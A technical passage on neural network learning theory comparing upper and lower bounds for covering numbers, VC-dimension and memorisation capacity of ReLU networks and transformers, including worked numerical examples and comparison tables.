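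w²L·(L log((w + 1)B) + log(1/ε)),

and when ε is not extremely small, this is order w²L² log(wB).

The upper bound comes from rounding the weights. Changing every weight by at most 2^(−b) changes the output by at most L(w + 1)^L·B^(L−1)·2^(−b). For a network with w = 100, L = 10, B = 1 and an allowed output error of 0.01, 77 binary places per weight are enough. The number of networks with weights rounded this way is an upper bound on the covering number.

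Ou and Bölcskei prove the lower bound, which holds when w and L are at least 60, using functions of one variable with order w²L evenly spaced bends. Some layers produce a tiny version of such a function, and the rest enlarge it by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Specifying the height of each bend to within ε then takes order L log(wB) bits.

The smooth functions have an entropy of order ε^(−d/s), and any class of networks that approximates all of them to within ε must have entropy of at least that order. With weights up to any fixed power of w, the error is therefore at least of order (w²L² log w)^(−s/d). Nagler's networks achieve this rate with weights no larger than 1, so the best rate for bounded weights is known up to a constant. They divide the cube into small cells and store the coefficients of a local polynomial for each cell. Storing a coefficient by itself would take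 order log(wL) digits, but smoothness makes the higher-order differences between neighbouring coefficients so small that one digit is enough for each difference.

Bounding the weights does not by itself change the VC-dimension, which depends only on the sign of the output. Dividing the weights of every layer by r, and adjusting the biases to match, divides the output by r^L and leaves its sign unchanged. The network can therefore still produce every sign pattern it could before, using weights no larger than 1.

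The entropy gives an upper bound that matches the lower bound if the outputs must also stay a fixed distance away from zero. Two networks with different sign patterns then differ by at least twice that distance at some point, so the number of patterns cannot exceed a covering number. With weights up to a fixed power of w and inputs in the unit cube, a network can shatter at most order w²L² log w points with this margin, and bit extraction achieves this bound. To shatter more points, a network needs weights larger than any fixed power of w, or outputs that shrink towards zero faster than w^(−cL) for every constant c.

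### Other activation functions and transformers

The gap is wider for some other networks and narrower for transformers with hard attention.

| Network | Largest known shattered set | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Step functions | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL·min{log W, W/L} |
| Piecewise polynomials of degree 2 or more | WL log(W/L) | min{WL² + WL log W, WU} |
| Sigmoid | W² | W⁴ |
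| Transformers with hard attention | WL log(TW/L) | WL log(TW) |

Ou and Bölcskei call the gap large for activation functions with pieces of degree 2 or more, such as the square of max(0, x). At equal width, the upper bound is about min{L, w} / log w times the lower bound once L exceeds log(wL). For 100 layers of 100 neurons, this ratio is about 15. The second factor of L in the upper bound comes from the polynomial degree, as explained earlier.

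Bartlett and colleagues write that closing this gap will require a technique other than bit extraction, but the general form of their limit on bit extraction does not show this. For pieces of degree 2, the limit allows a network to read order L² digits from each stored number, so it does not rule out a shattered set of order WL².

In transformers, the two bounds differ by only a constant factor once the sequence length T is at least the depth L. If T and W are both at least L, then (TW/L)² is at least TW, so log(TW/L) is at least half of log(TW). The lookup construction makes up for what bit extraction loses in deep networks. For shorter sequences, the transformer has the same gap as a ReLU network. Yang and colleagues fix all tokens except the last, so that the transformer acts on that token as an ordinary ReLU network.

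### Positions and labels in memorisation

For n separated points, with 1/δ and C at most polynomial in n, the minimum number of weights lies between order √n and order √(n log n). The constructions store the position of every point as well as its label, but the lower bound counts only the labels. A network of constant width with W weights can store and read order W² bits, so its size grows like the square root of the stored information. With r bits per position and log₂C per label, the ratio of the bounds is about

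√(1 + r/log₂C).

In the earlier example of a million points in 100 dimensions with δ = 0.01, a position takes 54 bits, so the ratio is about 7.4 for two classes, 2.5 for 1,024 classes and 1.9 for a million classes.

When the number of classes is a power of n, the number of binary digits in a label is of the same order as in a position, so the ratio is bounded. Vardi and colleagues derive a lower bound by treating each digit of a label as a separate question, and in this case that bound also rises to order √(n log n). The factor √(log n) is therefore unavoidable, and storing the positions better could save at most a constant factor.

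Yang and Yang compare their fully connected networks with their lower bounds for a fixed input dimension. The last column gives the factor by which w²L² may still exceed the minimum. The factors in the first three rows are for widths that are a power of n, so that log w is of order log n.

| Separation and classes | Construction | Lower bound | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1/δ) and log C of order log n | w²L² log w ≲ n log n | w²L² ≳ n | constant |
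| log(1/δ) of order log n, log C much smaller | w²L² log w ≲ n log n | w²L² ≳ n log C / log n | log n / log C |
| both at most (log n)ᵏ | w²L² log w ≲ n(log n)ᵏ | w²L² ≳ n / log n | (log n)ᵏ |
| either at least of order n | w²L ≲ n | w²L ≳ n | constant |

When the depth is a power of n, the networks of Vardi and colleagues exceed the lower bound on the number of weights by a factor of order (log n)². Those of Yang and Yang exceed it by a factor of order log n when the data has two classes. Both are closer to this bound than the earlier networks of limited depth.

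At other widths the two kinds of gap multiply. Shattering one chosen set of n points takes networks with w²L² log w of order n, while the construction for every separated set needs order n log n at every width. If C is a power of n, the lower bound also rises by a factor of log n, leaving only the gap in the VC-dimension. For two classes both gaps remain, and in networks of width about log n, w²L² may exceed the minimum by a factor of order (log n)² / log log n, which is about 90 for a million points, ignoring constants.

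The upper and lower bounds differ far more in their constants than in their growth rates. For a billion points, the explicit VC bound requires about 11,200 weights, while the smallest of the networks compared earlier has 283 million. The ratio is about 25,000, and the difference in growth rate, √(log₂n), accounts for a factor of only 5.5.

### Whether binary labels need the logarithm

For a fixed number of classes, Vardi and colleagues leave open whether the factor √(log n) is necessary or an artefact of their proof. The factor comes only from the positions of the points. If the points are evenly spaced, a network can compute each point's address by division instead of storing the positions. For this case, Yang and Yang cite a construction with w²L² of order n log C. With constant width and two classes, it uses order √n weights, which matches the lower bound.

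A counting argument shows why it is difficult to prove that arbitrary positions require larger networks. Suppose the n points can occupy any of T places, and draw M functions that each label every place yes or no at random. The probability that none of them fits a given labelled dataset is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^M, which is at most e^(−M/2ⁿ). There are fewer than (2T)ⁿ labelled datasets. With M = 2ⁿ·n·ln(2T), the expected number of datasets that no function fits is therefore below 1, so some list of M functions fits every dataset.

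Choosing one function from this list takes n + log₂(n·ln(2T)) bits. For a million points and a billion places, that is 1,000,025 bits, whereas storing the positions takes 30 million. To memorise every dataset, a network therefore needs to produce only slightly more than 2ⁿ sign patterns, so counting those patterns can't show that it needs more than order √n weights.

A stronger lower bound has to use some limitation of ReLU networks themselves. Siegel uses the limit on how many times the output can change sign, but at polynomial separation this limit does not constrain deep networks. A network of constant width with √n layers can have exponentially many straight pieces, far more than the number of places, so a single function may change sign wherever the dataset requires. An improved construction would need a network that computes something like the random list above, and the argument gives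 no way to build one.

### Separations between polynomial and exponential

Yang and Yang's table omits separations where log(1/δ) is larger than any power of log n but much smaller than n. At constant width and with two classes, their construction uses on the order of √(n·log(1/δ)) weights, and their lower bound is of order log(1/δ) + √n. The gap is largest when log(1/δ) = √n, where the bounds are of order n^(3/4) and n^(1/2), a factor of n^(1/4) apart. For a million points, that means about 31,600 weights against 1,000, ignoring constants.

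Most of this gap comes from storing each position to its full precision. In the same example, with δ = e^(−1,000) and 100 dimensions, a position takes about 1,490 binary digits. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* avoids storing full-precision positions by folding the line, as described earlier. According to Vardi and colleagues, its networks need on the order of n^(2/3) + log(1/δ) weights. When log(1/δ) = √n, this grows more slowly than n^(3/4).

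Combining the two methods removes the power of n. The combined method projects the points onto a line so that they are at least 2 apart, then repeatedly folds the line in half. For each pair of one lower and one upper point, at most four whole-number shifts of the upper half would bring them closer than 2. There are at most n²/4 pairs, so they rule out at most n² shifts, and a safe shift exists as long as half the line is longer than n². The folded line needs to be only two units longer than half the old one, to keep the two ends of the upper half apart after the shift.

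Each fold takes a constant number of neurons, because its jumps fit into the gaps between neighbouring points. After about log₂(1/δ) folds, plus a few that depend on d, the line has length of order n². In the example this takes about 1,450 folds, after which a position needs only 41 binary digits. The method of Vardi and colleagues then stores the positions and labels with order √(n log n) weights. For a fixed input dimension and C at most polynomial in n, the total is of order

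log(1/δ) + √(n log n).

The table compares the results for a million points with two labels, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. Memorising n points never takes more than order n weights, so the entries are capped at a million.

| Separation δ | Storing full positions | Folding first | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,000 |
| e^(−1,000) | 31,600 | 4,700 | 2,000 |
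| e^(−30,000) | 173,000 | 33,700 | 31,000 |
| e^(−100,000) | 316,000 | 103,700 | 101,000 |
| e^(−1,000,000) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The minimum number of weights is therefore known up to a factor of order √(log n) at every separation. If C is a power of n, the minimum is known up to a constant factor, because the lower bound then also contains √(n log n).

This requires at least log(1/δ) layers for the folds. For shallower networks, a gap that is a power of n remains. Suppose that L·log(w + 1) is at most half of log(1/δ), so that the output has too few straight pieces to fit every arrangement of the points. The inequality behind Yang and Yang's lower bound then gives either w²L ≳ n or

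w³L² ≳ n·log(1/δ).

When log(1/δ) = √n, the second condition requires a fully connected network to have at least order n/L^(1/3) weights. The best construction for such depths joins the projected points with straight segments and needs order n weights. Ignoring constants, for a million points, δ = e^(−1,000) and 100 layers, the lower bound is about 215,000 weights and the construction has a million.

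The lower bound is loose because its proof counts every on-off combination of the hidden neurons, which allows each weight wL bits. Counting layer by layer would give a lower bound of only order n/L. If a proof could count each weight once and allow it only order log(1/δ) bits, the lower bound would rise to order n and match the construction.
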